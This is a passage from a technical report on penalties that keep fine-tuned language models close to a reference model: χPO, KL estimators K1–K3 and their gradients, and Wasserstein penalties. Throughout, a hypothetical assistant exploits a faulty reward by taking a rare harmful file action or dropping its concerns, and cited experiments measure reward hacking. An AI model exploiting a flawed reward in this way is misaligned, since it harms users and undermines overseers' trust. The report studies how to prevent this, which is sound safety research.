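For a chatbot that answers a single message, penalising actions is equivalent to penalising occupancy, so current RLHF loses nothing by penalising actions. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to differ as developers train language models on long conversations and tool use. The assistant described earlier, which opens private files over 100 steps, is an example.

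### Chi-squared in preference training

Many developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model straight from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It turns the formula for the best model under reverse KL around, so that β ln[p(y)/q(y)] stands in for the reward. Training then adjusts the model until these implied rewards fit people's choices. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose a one-line change called χPO, which replaces ln t with

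t + ln t

This corresponds to a penalty of reverse KL plus half of chi-squared. The chi-squared part limits how common a rare output can become. The KL part keeps every probability above zero, which DPO's trick requires and chi-squared alone does not ensure. In the folder example at β = 0.1, this mixture allows a harmful share of 0.0009 percent. With the reward that ignores concerns, the model still raises a concern in about one of every 65,000 requests, whereas pure chi-squared would stop it from raising any.

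Huang and colleagues prove that χPO does nearly as well as any comparison model that the data cover well. Up to constants, and with β set to suit the comparison, the shortfall in true reward is at most

√[C × ln(N/δ)/n]

Here n is the number of preference pairs, N is the number of candidate models, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and C is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence between the comparison model and the reference. A model that always gives the plain answer has C = 1/0.60 = 1.67. A model that always takes a one-in-a-million action has C = 1,000,000, so matching it would take 600,000 times as much data. DPO's corresponding guarantee depends on the worst-covered candidate model, even when the comparison model is well covered.

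In a small example from the paper, the reference model gives a safe answer half the time, each of two unusual answers with probability 1/(2n), and a useless answer the rest of the time. The safe answer is worth ½. One unusual answer is worth 1 and the other nothing, but there is a good chance that the data contain neither, so training may pick the wrong one. With n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, DPO's best model gives the worthless unusual answer 96 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for χPO's. Raising β to 0.1 would reduce DPO's figure to 13 percent, but Huang and colleagues also construct a harder case in which DPO fails at every β.

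The guarantee assumes that the preference pairs came from the reference model, that people's choices follow a standard statistical model, and that the best model is among the candidates. The guarantee's hidden constant grows exponentially with the range of the reward. *SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) changes the loss function to extend the method to preference labels that are partly corrupted or must stay private.

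### Objections to relying on a divergence

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, argue that staying close to the initial model is not cautious enough. They are concerned about answers that appear only once or twice in the preference data. Under the standard model of preferences, people choose a bad answer over a good one 27 percent of the time if its reward is 1 lower. If one such choice is the only evidence about the bad answer, training can give that answer a high probability. They prove that in a problem with three answers, DPO, χPO with β up to ⅓, and two other methods have at least about a 10 percent chance of losing more than 0.15 of a possible 1 in reward. This is true however large the dataset is, and even though the best available model is close to the initial one.

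The opposite error occurs when a good answer appears in only one comparison and loses it by chance. Training then makes the answer rarer, even though the initial model was right to favour it. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that the same methods can damage a good initial model in this way.

Neither result contradicts Huang and colleagues' guarantee, because Rashidinejad and Tian allow the preference data to come from other models. An answer can then be common in the initial model and rare in the data, or the reverse. A divergence from the initial model therefore measures distance from the wrong distribution when the reward is reliable only near the data. This objection applies to many projects, because developers often reuse existing datasets. Rashidinejad and Tian's method drops the divergence, gives more weight to well-covered answers and reduces the influence of labels that appear unreliable.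 It beat DPO by up to 13 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of chat quality.

A related problem arises when the reference is a model trained to predict a trusted person's actions. The predictor has to allow for its own uncertainty, so it gives some probability to actions the person would never take. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) shows that staying close to the predictor in reverse KL therefore does not mean staying close to the person. If the one-in-a-million harmful action comes only from the predictor's uncertainty, "Rare harm" is 0.0059 nats from the predictor but infinitely far from the person. The paper also finds that preventing near-maximal reward takes a fairly tight KL limit, which can be loosened only very slowly as the predictor gets more training data.

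Other objections apply to every divergence. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a paper on training with automatic checkers, notes that a KL penalty limits how much a model changes but not the direction of the change. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) argues that penalizing divergence from a reference model requires a good reference. If the reference is poor, a strong penalty keeps the trained model poor, and a weak penalty lets it exploit the reward.

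Chi-squared makes this trade-off sharper because it limits useful new behavior as strongly as harmful behavior. Suppose the reference solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts, and a correct solution earns a reward of 1. At β = 0.1, the best model under reverse KL solves it 69 percent of the time, compared with 0.06 percent under chi-squared. Resetting the reference to the trained model after each round could raise the success rate about sixfold per round, to 68 percent after five. But the same resets would also raise the rate of a rewarded harmful action from one in a million to 27 percent after seven rounds.

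Direct evidence also suggests that a KL penalty may make little difference in practice. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training Llama-3.1-8B on scores from a judge model that does not reason before scoring, with KL penalty strengths of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Reward hacking, as measured by a stronger judge model, was similar at all five settings. The experiment did not include chi-squared, so it doesn't show whether a different divergence would have helped or whether the judge's errors were too common for any penalty of this kind. If a bad answer is already common in the reference, a small rise in its ratio is enough for it to dominate, so even chi-squared gives little protection.

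## How estimating KL from samples changes what is penalised

The last two sections described the best models on the assumption that training penalises exactly the divergence in its formula. For KL, whether this holds depends on how the training code estimates the divergence, because nobody can compute the KL between two models' whole answers exactly. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are about 10^2,588 possible answers of 500 tokens, and the exact sum has a term for each. The chain rule turns this sum into one KL per position, but the code still has to average over openings that the trained model writes. Computing the KL exactly at even one position requires both models' probabilities for all 150,000 tokens, which uses a lot of memory. Most training code therefore compares the two models' probabilities only for the tokens that the trained model wrote.

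### Three estimators

For a sampled token, let r be its reference probability divided by its trained probability, the inverse of the earlier ratio t. Three estimators are in common use, known by the names John Schulman gave them in a 2020 blog post. The last two columns apply the estimators to the "rewording" model from the folder example, treating each response as a single token.

| Estimator | Formula | r = 0.5 | r = 2 | Average | Standard deviation |
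|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | −ln r | 0.693 | −0.693 | 0.208 | 0.62 |
| K2 | ½(ln r)² | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.216 | 0.07 |
| K3 | r − 1 − ln r | 0.193 | 0.307 | 0.208 | 0.09 |

In "rewording", the reworded answer became twice as common, so its r is 0.5, and the plain answer became half as common, so its r is 2. K1 is the log-ratio, so its average is the reverse KL, although a single value can be negative. K3 adds r − 1 to K1. This term averages to zero over the trained model's outputs, because the average of r is Σ p × q/p = Σ q = 1. It cancels most of the noise, and K3 is never negative. K2 is slightly off on average and becomes less accurate as the difference between the two models grows.

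K3 loses its advantage when something has become much rarer than in the reference. In "lost concern", raising a concern has r = 1,000 and a K3 value of 992, but the model does it only once in 10,000 requests, so a batch of 1,000 responses has a 90 percent chance of containing no concerns. In such a batch, K3 gives an estimate of about 0.008 and K1 gives 0.108, when the true reverse KL is 0.107. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show the same problem in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, using a narrow bell curve and a wide one whose true KL is 1.13. K3's variance is infinite in this case. In four runs of 10,000 samples, K3 averaged between 0.66 and 0.98, while K1 averaged about 1.13 each time.

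### In the reward or in the loss

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model by following a gradient, the direction in parameter space that increases a quantity fastest. For any estimator k, the gradient of its average over the trained model's outputs has two parts:

∇ Σ p k = Σ p ∇k + Σ p k ∇ln p

The ∇k term comes from changes in the estimate for a given token, and the ∇ln p term from changes in how often the model writes that token. A correct penalty needs both terms, but most code computes only one.

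Code that subtracts the estimate from the reward, as earlier RLHF systems did with K1, treats the estimate as a fixed number and computes Σ p k ∇ln p. Other code adds the estimate to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, which GRPO (the training method described earlier) made common with K3. This code differentiates the estimate with the sampled tokens held fixed, so it computes Σ p ∇k.

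For K1 in the loss, the reference drops out because its probabilities don't depend on the trained model's parameters. This leaves ∇k = ∇ln p, and

Σ p ∇ln p = Σ ∇p = ∇ Σ p = ∇1 = 0

Adding the K1 estimate of KL to the loss penalises nothing on average, because its expected gradient is zero. Putting K1 in the reward gives the correct KL gradient on average, because the only term it leaves out is the one that averages to zero.

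For K3 in the loss, ∇k = (1 − r) ∇ln p. The 1 contributes zero, as before, and the rest is

−Σ p r ∇ln p = −Σ q ∇ln p = ∇KL(q‖p)

This is the gradient of forward KL, though the code usually labels the term reverse KL. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, call the effect incidental, because it comes entirely from the r − 1 that Schulman added to reduce noise. (Their "reverse" KL is what this report calls forward KL.) *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same results for all three estimators.

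In each case, the gradient is a weight times ∇ln p, averaged over sampled tokens. A positive weight makes the sampled token less likely, and a negative one makes it more likely.

| Estimator and place | Weight | r = 0.001 | r = 0.5 | r = 2 | r = 1,000 | What it penalises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in reward | −ln r | 6.91 | 0.69 | −0.69 | −6.91 | Reverse KL |
| K2 in loss | −ln r | 6.91 | 0.69 | −0.69 | −6.91 | Reverse KL |
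| K1 in loss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Nothing |
| K3 in loss | 1 − r | 0.999 | 0.5 | −1 | −999 | Forward KL |
| K3 in reward | r − 1 − ln r | 5.91 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 992 | Reverse KL minus forward KL |

The harmful action in "rare harm" has r = 0.001. K3 in the loss pushes it down with a weight of 0.999, only twice the weight for a token whose probability has doubled. Reverse KL gives it a weight of 6.91. In a simulation with 100 possible outputs, Tang and Munos confirmed that training with K3 in the loss converges to the best model for forward KL rather than reverse KL.

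Using K3 in the reward is sometimes worse than using no penalty. It penalises tokens most heavily when they are already much too rare, and because it subtracts forward KL, it rewards the model for dropping outputs. "Lost concern" has a reverse KL of 0.107 and a forward KL of 0.598, so K3 in the reward would count it as an improvement of 0.49 nats.

### Whole answers

The table is exact for a single token. Over a whole answer, K3 in the loss adds up the forward KL at each position, but the text before each position is sampled from the trained model, whereas a true forward KL would sample it from the reference. If the trained model now almost never starts an answer with a concern, the words that would follow such a start hardly count in the penalty, however often the reference writes them. Tang and Munos point out that the resulting update is not the gradient of any standard divergence between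 whole answers.

Any estimator that code adds to the loss token by token also misses how each token affects the KL at later tokens. An early token may be equally likely under both models but lead into text that the reference would rarely write. The extra KL then arises at the later tokens, and the loss does not penalise the early token for it. K1 in the reward does, because each token's weight includes the log-ratios of the tokens after it. Liu and colleagues prove that K2 in the loss has the same gradient as K1 in the reward, but their proof treats the whole answer as a single choice. Code that sums K2 over tokens gets the right direction of KL at each position but still leaves out the effects on later tokens.

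### What happened in training runs

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the 7,500 training questions of MATH, a set of competition problems. They put either K1 or K3 in either the reward or the loss, at penalty strengths of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They then tested the models on other mathematics questions and on college physics, chemistry and biology.

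K1 in the reward was stable and gave the best scores, while K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every penalty strength. K1 in the loss was unstable at some strengths for both models. Shah and colleagues suggest that its gradient averages zero but still adds noise to each batch. K3 in the loss was stable but scored lower than K1 in the reward. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the relative gain from using K1 in the reward was 19.06 percent on the science questions and 6.21 percent on mathematics. Llama gained more on mathematics (15.94 percent) than on science (3.65 percent), so the evidence that a correct gradient helps more outside the training subject is weak.

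Another of their tests separates the effect of the estimator from the effect of where it is placed. K3 worked well when they added the estimate to both the reward and the loss, which supplies both parts of the gradient. This configuration had the best science scores of those they compared, while K1 in the reward had the best mathematics scores. They also found that the forward KL from the original model stayed lower with K3 in the loss than with K1 in the reward, as the derivation predicts, but they say this doesn't explain the difference in scores.

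Tang and Munos found that using K3 in the loss instead of a correct gradient mattered little when the model stayed close to the reference. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH with β = 0.001, both methods reached about the same reward for a given amount of KL. The two weights are almost equal near r = 1; at r = 0.99 they are 0.0100 and 0.01005. But when they trained the 8B model to imitate a 70B one, whose distribution was far from its own at the start, a correct gradient steadily reduced the reverse KL, while K3 in the loss did little to reduce it. A gradient that also included the effects on later tokens reduced it faster still.

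Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models using GRPO with a much stronger penalty, β = 0.5. With K1 in the loss, the smaller model's training curves were almost the same as without a penalty, and late in training, the larger model drifted further from the reference than it did without one. K2 in the loss kept both models closer to the reference than K3 did. The table shows average scores on mathematics benchmarks.

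| Training | 7B model | 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.0 | 16.0 |
| No penalty | 41.4 | 31.3 |
| K1 in loss | 41.8 | 30.9 |
| K2 in loss | 29.6 | 24.0 |
| K3 in loss | 31.4 | 24.1 |

The two penalties that worked also reduced accuracy the most. Shah and colleagues similarly found that scores fell as β rose, and that training without a penalty scored highest on a code-reasoning task. Benchmark accuracy is thus a poor test of whether a penalty works. None of these experiments used a faulty reward, the case in which the difference between the two directions of KL matters most.

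### When a correct estimator fails

In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) put K1 in the reward under GRPO, and training collapsed for all three Qwen3 models they tried, with 1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters. This seems to contradict Shah and colleagues' result. The collapse probably came from how GRPO scales rewards. It subtracts the average reward of each group of answers, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If all the answers are correct, their rewards differ only through the KL penalty, and the division makes those differences about as large as the usual difference between a right answer and a wrong one, whatever the value of β. Liu and colleagues give an example in which rewards of 0.99999 and 1.00001 become about −0.87 and +0.87. Shah and colleagues subtracted the average reward of the other answers but did not divide by the standard deviation,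 so β still set the strength of the penalty.

Yao and colleagues therefore scale the task reward before adding the penalty, which for each token is the sum of the K1 values from that token to the end of the answer. With this method, the 30B model's Pass@16 was 96.1 percent on MATH500 and 45.2 percent on the 2025 AIME competition, compared with 90.2 and 22.0 percent with a KL term in the loss. The 4B model did better on AIME with the term in the loss, at 50.9 percent compared with 42.2.

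They also prefer K1 to K3 for this method because K3 is never negative, so a sum of K3 values pushes every token in the same direction. But they found K1's advantage mainly in runs with forward KL. For reverse KL on the 1.7B model, their final scores over six benchmarks average 52.2 percent with K1 and 52.4 percent with K3.

All four groups agree that K3 in the loss does not give the gradient of reverse KL between whole answers, and that an estimator can have the correct average and still give the wrong gradient. They disagree on what should replace K3 in the loss. Shah and colleagues recommend K1 in the reward, while Liu and colleagues consider K2 in the loss equally good. Yao and colleagues show that K1 in the reward is unsafe with GRPO's scaling.

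### Corrections by developers

*DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps K3 in the loss but multiplies it by the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the version that wrote it. The two versions differ because developers usually generate a large batch of answers and then update the model several times. The correction matters even when they are identical. The ratio then equals 1, but its gradient is ∇ln p, so the weight becomes

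(1 − r) + (r − 1 − ln r) = −ln r

which is the weight for reverse KL. For a token with r = 1,000, it falls in size from 999 to 6.9. The DeepSeek report blames such very large weights for noisy updates that degraded the model's outputs and made training unstable. The correction applies token by token, so it still leaves out the effects on later tokens.

For its V4 models, DeepSeek trains specialists with GRPO, then merges them by training one model to imitate them on text that model generates. According to *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), a technical blog post, the merging step minimises reverse KL to each specialist over the full vocabulary. Because the KL at each position is summed exactly, there is no need to choose among the K1, K2 and K3 estimators, although the text before each position is still sampled.

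Other developers have moved to K2. Amos notes in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) that Kimi k1.5 uses it in an update for reverse KL. Liu and colleagues say that the OpenRLHF training library has adopted their version. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses K2 for models that do not write strictly from left to right. It estimates KL for whole answers, where r can be very large, and reports that K3 was too unstable.

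### Checking what a training run penalises

The label in the code or paper doesn't reliably show which divergence is penalised. *DeepTool*, for example, labels the K3 formula reverse KL and puts it in the loss, where it would act as forward KL if its coefficient were not zero. The KL chart from a training run doesn't show which one is penalised either, because an average of K3 values is a valid estimate of reverse KL even when its gradient penalises forward KL.

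A reader of the code needs to know which model wrote the samples, because the results above apply to text from the trained model. Amos shows that when the reference model wrote the text, the log-ratio ln(q/p) in the loss gives a correct gradient for forward KL, because the sampling does not depend on the trained model.

Next comes the weight on ∇ln p. If the code blocks gradients through the estimate and subtracts it from the reward, the weight is the estimate itself. If the estimate is in the loss, Liu and colleagues' rule is to differentiate it with respect to ln p. The result can be compared with the slopes f′(t) in the previous section, because the gradient of an f-divergence is

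∇ Σ q f(p/q) = Σ p f′(t) ∇ln p

A weight of ln t, for example, corresponds to reverse KL. Adding a constant to the weight has no effect on average. The weight for an f-divergence never falls as t rises, because f is convex. When K3 is used in the reward, its weight falls as t rises for every t below 1, so it does not correspond to any f-divergence.

The rule also works for penalties outside this family. For the penalty used in MiniMax-01, Liu and colleagues derive a weight of p − q, which corresponds to the squared difference between the two probabilities. This weight can't exceed 1, which helps stability, but it is only 0.001 for "rare harm", so the penalty would barely counteract the harmful action.

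Implementation details can also change the penalty's effect after this calculation. Scaling the reward after subtracting the penalty changes the effective β, as in the GRPO runs that collapsed. A correction like DeepSeek's works only if the code lets gradients flow through the probability ratio. Rounding can also remove the penalty when the models are almost identical, as at the start of training. In Amos's example, 32-bit arithmetic rounds a log-ratio of 0.00000001 to zero, though the gradient from the reward may be much larger than the penalty's at that stage.

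A small test run can check all of this. Suppose a model chooses between two outputs, one of which the reference model picks 1 percent of the time. That output earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0. With β = 0.2 and enough samples, the trained model should choose the rewarded output about 60 percent of the time if the code penalises reverse KL, and about 80 percent if it penalises forward KL. With K1 in the loss or K3 in the reward, that share should approach 100 percent.

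## Using Wasserstein distance to say which outputs are alike

Every f-divergence adds up a function of each output's probability ratio, so swapping the labels of two outputs doesn't change the total, and similarity in meaning has no effect on it. *Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with models naming a small cat in a picture. The reference model favours "cat", one trained model favours "kitten" and another favours "table". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reference gives "cat" a probability of 0.90 and the other two words 0.05 each, and that each trained model swaps the probability of "cat" with that of its own favourite. Reverse KL is then 0.85 × ln 18 = 2.46 nats for both trained models, total variation is 0.85 for both, and every other f-divergence is also the same for both. If the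 distance from "cat" is set to 0.1 for "kitten" and 1 for "table", the Wasserstein distance from the reference is 0.085 for the "kitten" model and 0.85 for the "table" model.

### The transport problem and its dual

Wasserstein distance, as defined earlier, is the cost of the cheapest transport plan γ from the reference to the trained model. The same number solves a second problem, called the dual. Imagine a haulier who charges ψ(a) to collect a unit of probability from a and φ(b) to deliver one to b. Nobody will pay more than the direct cost of the move, so the haulier maximises

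Σ ψ(a) q(a) + Σ φ(b) p(b), with ψ(a) + φ(b) ≤ c(a, b) for every pair

The highest possible income equals the lowest possible transport cost. When the costs are themselves distances, one function h can replace the two price lists:

Wasserstein = max over h of Σ h(y) [p(y) − q(y)], with |h(a) − h(b)| ≤ c(a, b)

Here h is any score that differs between two outputs by no more than the cost of moving between them. For "rewording", a score of 0.1 for the reworded answer and 0 for everything else gives 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.03. A Wasserstein distance of 0.03 therefore guarantees that no score of this kind has changed its average by more than 0.03. (Developers can also train a network to find h, as "Testing whether two versions of a model behave alike" describes.)

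### The Sinkhorn procedure

For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a transport plan has 22.5 billion entries, and training needs a new plan at every position in every answer. Na and colleagues therefore use an approximation that rewards the plan for being spread out, by subtracting 1/λ times its entropy from the cost. The larger λ is, the closer the result is to the exact distance. The best plan then has the form

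γ(a, b) = v(a) K(a, b) u(b), with K(a, b) = exp(−λ c(a, b))

and the Sinkhorn procedure finds u and v as follows:

1. Compute K once, and set every u and v to 1.
2. For each b, set u(b) to p(b) divided by Σ K(a, b) v(a), summed over a. The plan now delivers the right amounts to the trained model.
3. For each a, set v(a) to q(a) divided by Σ K(a, b) u(b), summed over b. The plan now takes the right amounts from the reference, but the deliveries are slightly off again.
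4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until u settles. The penalty for token b is φ(b) = (1/λ) ln u(b).

The last formula in the paper has a minus sign, which contradicts the paper's definition of u and would turn the penalty into a bonus. The sign is probably a misprint, because the penalties measured in training rise with KL.

In "rewording", the penalty for the reworded answer should end up 0.1 higher than the penalty for the plain one. With λ = 100, the gap is 0.007 after one round, 0.062 after five and 0.0996 after ten. When Na and colleagues cut the number of rounds from ten to five in training, their model's win rate against one trained with reverse KL fell from 0.608 to 0.328.

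The scale of the distances matters too. In the experiments, the ten most likely tokens at a given position were about 3.6 apart on average. At λ = 100, a distance of 3.6 gives a K of e^−360, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Unless a reimplementation rescales the distances or works with logarithms, the procedure will treat no two tokens as similar.

Two shortcuts keep the amount of computation small. The procedure keeps only each token's 512 nearest neighbours and treats all other tokens as infinitely far away. At each position, it considers individually only the 128 most likely tokens under each model and the token that the model wrote, and groups the rest together. Training time rose by 2.5 percent, from 4.48 to 4.59 hours per 1,000 steps, and peak memory use rose from 64 to 79 gigabytes.

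Training subtracts βφ from the reward for each token the model writes. At a single position this gives the correct gradient, because φ(b) is the slope of the distance as p(b) changes. Over a whole answer the gradient is only approximate, because the distance also includes the collection charges ψ, which the paper treats as constant even though they depend on the tokens the model wrote earlier.

### Seven penalties compared

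Na and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, to summarise Reddit posts and to hold helpful conversations. Their Wasserstein penalty weighted each shift of probability from one token to another by the distance between the two tokens' embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. For each penalty they compared, they tried eight strengths and reported the best model. They then had GPT-4 compare the models' answers to 50 prompts, and repeated this five times. The table gives the share of comparisons each model won against the supervised model it started from and against the model trained with reverse KL.

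| Penalty | Summaries, against supervised | Dialogue, against supervised | Summaries, against reverse KL | Dialogue, against reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.848 | 0.828 | – | – |
| Forward KL | 0.316 | 0.808 | 0.040 | 0.564 |
| JS | 0.540 | 0.744 | 0.204 | 0.424 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 0.724 | 0.792 | 0.304 | 0.524 |
| Total variation | 0.364 | 0.748 | 0.052 | 0.376 |
| Chi-squared | 0.904 | 0.796 | 0.540 | 0.344 |
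| Wasserstein | 0.924 | 0.852 | 0.608 | 0.616 |

Wasserstein comes first in every column. With 250 comparisons per figure, the standard error is two to three percentage points, so the gap between 0.852 and 0.828 on dialogue could easily be due to chance. The direct comparisons with reverse KL are stronger evidence, since 0.608 and 0.616 are both more than three standard errors above one half. The advantage was smaller on the larger Gemma-7B, where Wasserstein's win rate against reverse KL on summaries was 0.532. A test on programming problems used unit tests instead of a judge model to decide which answers were correct. CodeGemma-7B solved 8.79 percent of 5,000 problems with the Wasserstein penalty and 8.32 percent with reverse KL, a difference of about 24 problems.

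The low scores of the other f-divergences may have more to do with how training applied them than with the divergences themselves. Na and colleagues blame probability ratios that explode and make training unstable, but the gradient problem from the previous section could also explain the scores. For each f-divergence, Na and colleagues subtract β f(t)/t from the reward, where t is the token's probability ratio. PPO, their reinforcement learning algorithm, normally treats the reward as a fixed number, so the weight on ∇ln p is f(t)/t when it should be f′(t).

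For reverse KL, the two differ only by a harmless constant. But for forward KL, a token that has become half as likely as in the reference gets a penalty of 1.39, and one that has become twice as likely gets a bonus of 0.35. Both push the model further from the reference. JS, total variation, chi-squared and the α-divergence also penalise tokens that are already too rare. If the code works this way, only the comparison between Wasserstein and reverse KL is fair.

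Those two penalties mostly agree. Na and colleagues scaled each by its chosen β, put both on a common range, and found a correlation of 0.917 between them. The Wasserstein penalty was more lenient, rising by 0.579 for each unit of KL. Much of the disagreement should come from swaps between similar words. In the model's answer to a question about the largest fair in Massachusetts, for example, probability had moved between words of similar meaning at the word "fairs". The KL penalty for that word was large, while the Wasserstein penalty was very small.

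The judge rated summaries for relevance, coherence, consistency and fluency, and dialogue for helpfulness. Leniency towards synonyms could well improve all of these ratings, but the experiments did not test whether it also permits dangerous changes or makes reward hacking easier. The largest models had about seven billion parameters, far fewer than leading models.

### The cost decides what counts as a large change

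As the folder example showed, whoever sets the costs can decide the ranking. Raising the cost of reaching the harmful action from 1 to 1,000 raises the distance for "rare harm" from 0.001 to 0.999. The cost expresses the developer's judgement of how bad the action is.

An f-divergence gives the developer no way to specify which outputs are alike. Wasserstein distance lets the developer state that judgement openly, but the developer has to anticipate the harm and be able to recognise it in the outputs. The transport costs can also differ by direction. If moving probability into the harmful category costs 1,000 and moving it out costs 1, a model that has become safer would not score as badly as one that has become more dangerous.

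A high cost works differently as a training penalty. Each unit of probability moved costs the same, however much has moved already. Perfect training therefore moves all the probability of each reference output a to whichever output b has the highest value of

R(b) − β c(a, b)

If the harmful action earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, moving probability to the harmful action gains more reward than it loses to the penalty whenever the transport cost is below 1/β. At β = 0.1, that threshold is 10, so the assistant always takes the harmful action at a cost of 9, but at a cost of 11 it takes it once in a million requests, as the reference does. The entropy term in Sinkhorn's approximation makes this change only slightly more gradual. With λ = 100, the rate still falls from almost always to about once in 22,000 requests as the cost rises from 9.9 to 10.1.

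The reverse KL penalty protects better against actions that are rarer in the reference, but the Wasserstein penalty ignores rarity, so adopting an action the reference never takes is penalized no more than adopting a common one. The threshold also rises with the reward, so if a faulty reward model gives the harmful action 50 instead of 1, the distance to that action has to exceed 500. As with JS, the developer needs to know the largest reward an output could earn.

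### When embeddings set the costs

There are too many pairs of tokens to set a distance for each by hand, so Na and colleagues use the distances between embeddings. In many models, embeddings distinguish less between related and unrelated words than the "kitten" example suggests. *LLaCO* (2026) finds that 94.8 to 99.9 percent of pairs of token embeddings in eight models are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1. If the embeddings are scaled to length 1, all of those pairs are between 1.34 and 1.48 apart. When distances are this uniform, Wasserstein distance is close to a multiple of total variation, except that shifting probability between the few tokens with nearby embeddings counts for less.

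The near neighbours are often spelling variants. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) finds clusters such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats", while words related only in meaning, such as "cat" and "dog", are less similar. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) links the most similar tokens in each of six models, and 26 to 42 percent of the links join tokens that differ only in capital letters or surrounding spaces. Some models don't have this near-perpendicular structure. Guha identifies Gemma 7B as an extreme outlier, which might help explain why the Wasserstein penalty gained so little on that model.

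A more serious failure is that embeddings can put opposites close together. Embedding models learn what a word means from the words around it, and "safe" and "unsafe" appear in similar sentences. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives this as the reason a sentence and its negation end up with similar vectors.

The evidence for single words fairly consistently suggests that cosine similarity does little to separate antonyms from synonyms. *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (Korun, 2026) studies eleven mostly older models and reports cosines of 0.65 to 0.75 for antonyms in the same cluster. But words in the same cluster are similar by selection, so a comparison with synonyms is more informative. *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections* (2026) makes this comparison for OpenAI's text-embedding-3 models and two older methods, and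 finds that synonyms and antonyms have much the same spread of cosines. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) finds that cosine barely separates the two in the internal activations of three language models. A simple classifier trained on Llama 3.1's activations nevertheless recognised antonyms with up to 98 percent accuracy, so the activations contain information about the difference that a plain distance between them doesn't capture.

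Embeddings of whole sentences can also place opposite meanings close together. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) gave ten embedding models a sentence, a close paraphrase and a negated version, and tested which of the two was placed nearer the original. On average, eight recent general-purpose models placed the negated version nearer 23 percent of the time. In *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) found that an antonym or an added negation moved embeddings less than expected in every model they tested this way, including large language models.

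Long texts make this worse, because one word changes little of the whole. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence about research grants. Changing "may" to "may very well" gives a sentence with a similarity of 0.96 to the original, while negating the original gives 0.98. If the distance between two texts is 1 minus their similarity, the harmless edit is 0.04 from the original and the reversal is 0.02. Suppose "lost concern" arose because the assistant began to write "none of the files seem to be in use" where the reference wrote "some of the files seem to be in use", and the embedding put the two versions 0.02 apart. The Wasserstein distance would then be 0.002 instead of 0.100, well below the 0.030 for "rewording".

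One repair, from *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016), adjusts word vectors to push listed antonyms apart and pull listed synonyms together. Another, from Cao, gives more weight to the dimensions of an embedding that respond to negation. With 200 training examples, Cao's method raised the eight models' average accuracy from 59 to 74 percent on a harder test that combines negation with antonyms. Both methods correct only the kinds of opposition covered by their lists or examples. A developer who cares about a particular distinction, such as whether a file is safe to delete, could train a classifier for it and use the classifier's predictions to set the distance between individual outputs.

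### Choosing among sampled answers

Wasserstein distance can also guide the choice between answers without any further training. Best-of-N sampling draws N answers from a model and returns the one with the highest reward. A larger N gives flaws in the reward model more chances to decide the winner. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, analyse a variant that returns the answer y with the highest value of

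R(y) − β × average of [1 − cos(e(y), e(y′))]

where e(y) is the embedding of y and the average runs over all N answers y′. This average is the exact Wasserstein distance from the sampled answers to a model that always gives y. All the probability has to move to a single answer, so only one transport plan is possible and Sinkhorn's procedure is unnecessary.

For a version of the method that picks its answer at random from an optimised distribution, Ichihara and colleagues prove that the penalty is equivalent to preparing for the worst possible error in the reward, as long as the error differs between any two answers by at most β times the cost between them. This error plays the role of h in the dual. The method therefore assumes that the reward model makes nearly the same error on answers with similar embeddings. If an embedding puts "safe to delete" next to "not safe to delete", the guarantee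 doesn't cover a reward model that confuses them. The embedding model in their experiments, all-mpnet-base-v2, scored 31 percent on the harder negation test that Cao used, where guessing would score 33 percent.

They drew 128 answers per prompt from a version of Mistral 7B, chose among them with each of five reward models, and used a sixth as the judge. On general instructions, the Wasserstein variant made almost no difference, winning between 49.0 and 50.7 percent of comparisons with ordinary best-of-N. Its largest gains were on harmlessness, where it won 62.2 and 57.1 percent with the two reward models that agreed least with the judge. With the reward model behind the 62.2 percent result, picking an answer at random also beat ordinary best-of-N, at 52.7 percent, so the penalty helped most where the reward was almost useless. A much simpler rule that favours longer answers did about as well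 overall, winning 50.1 to 52.0 percent on general instructions and up to 54.8 percent on harmlessness.

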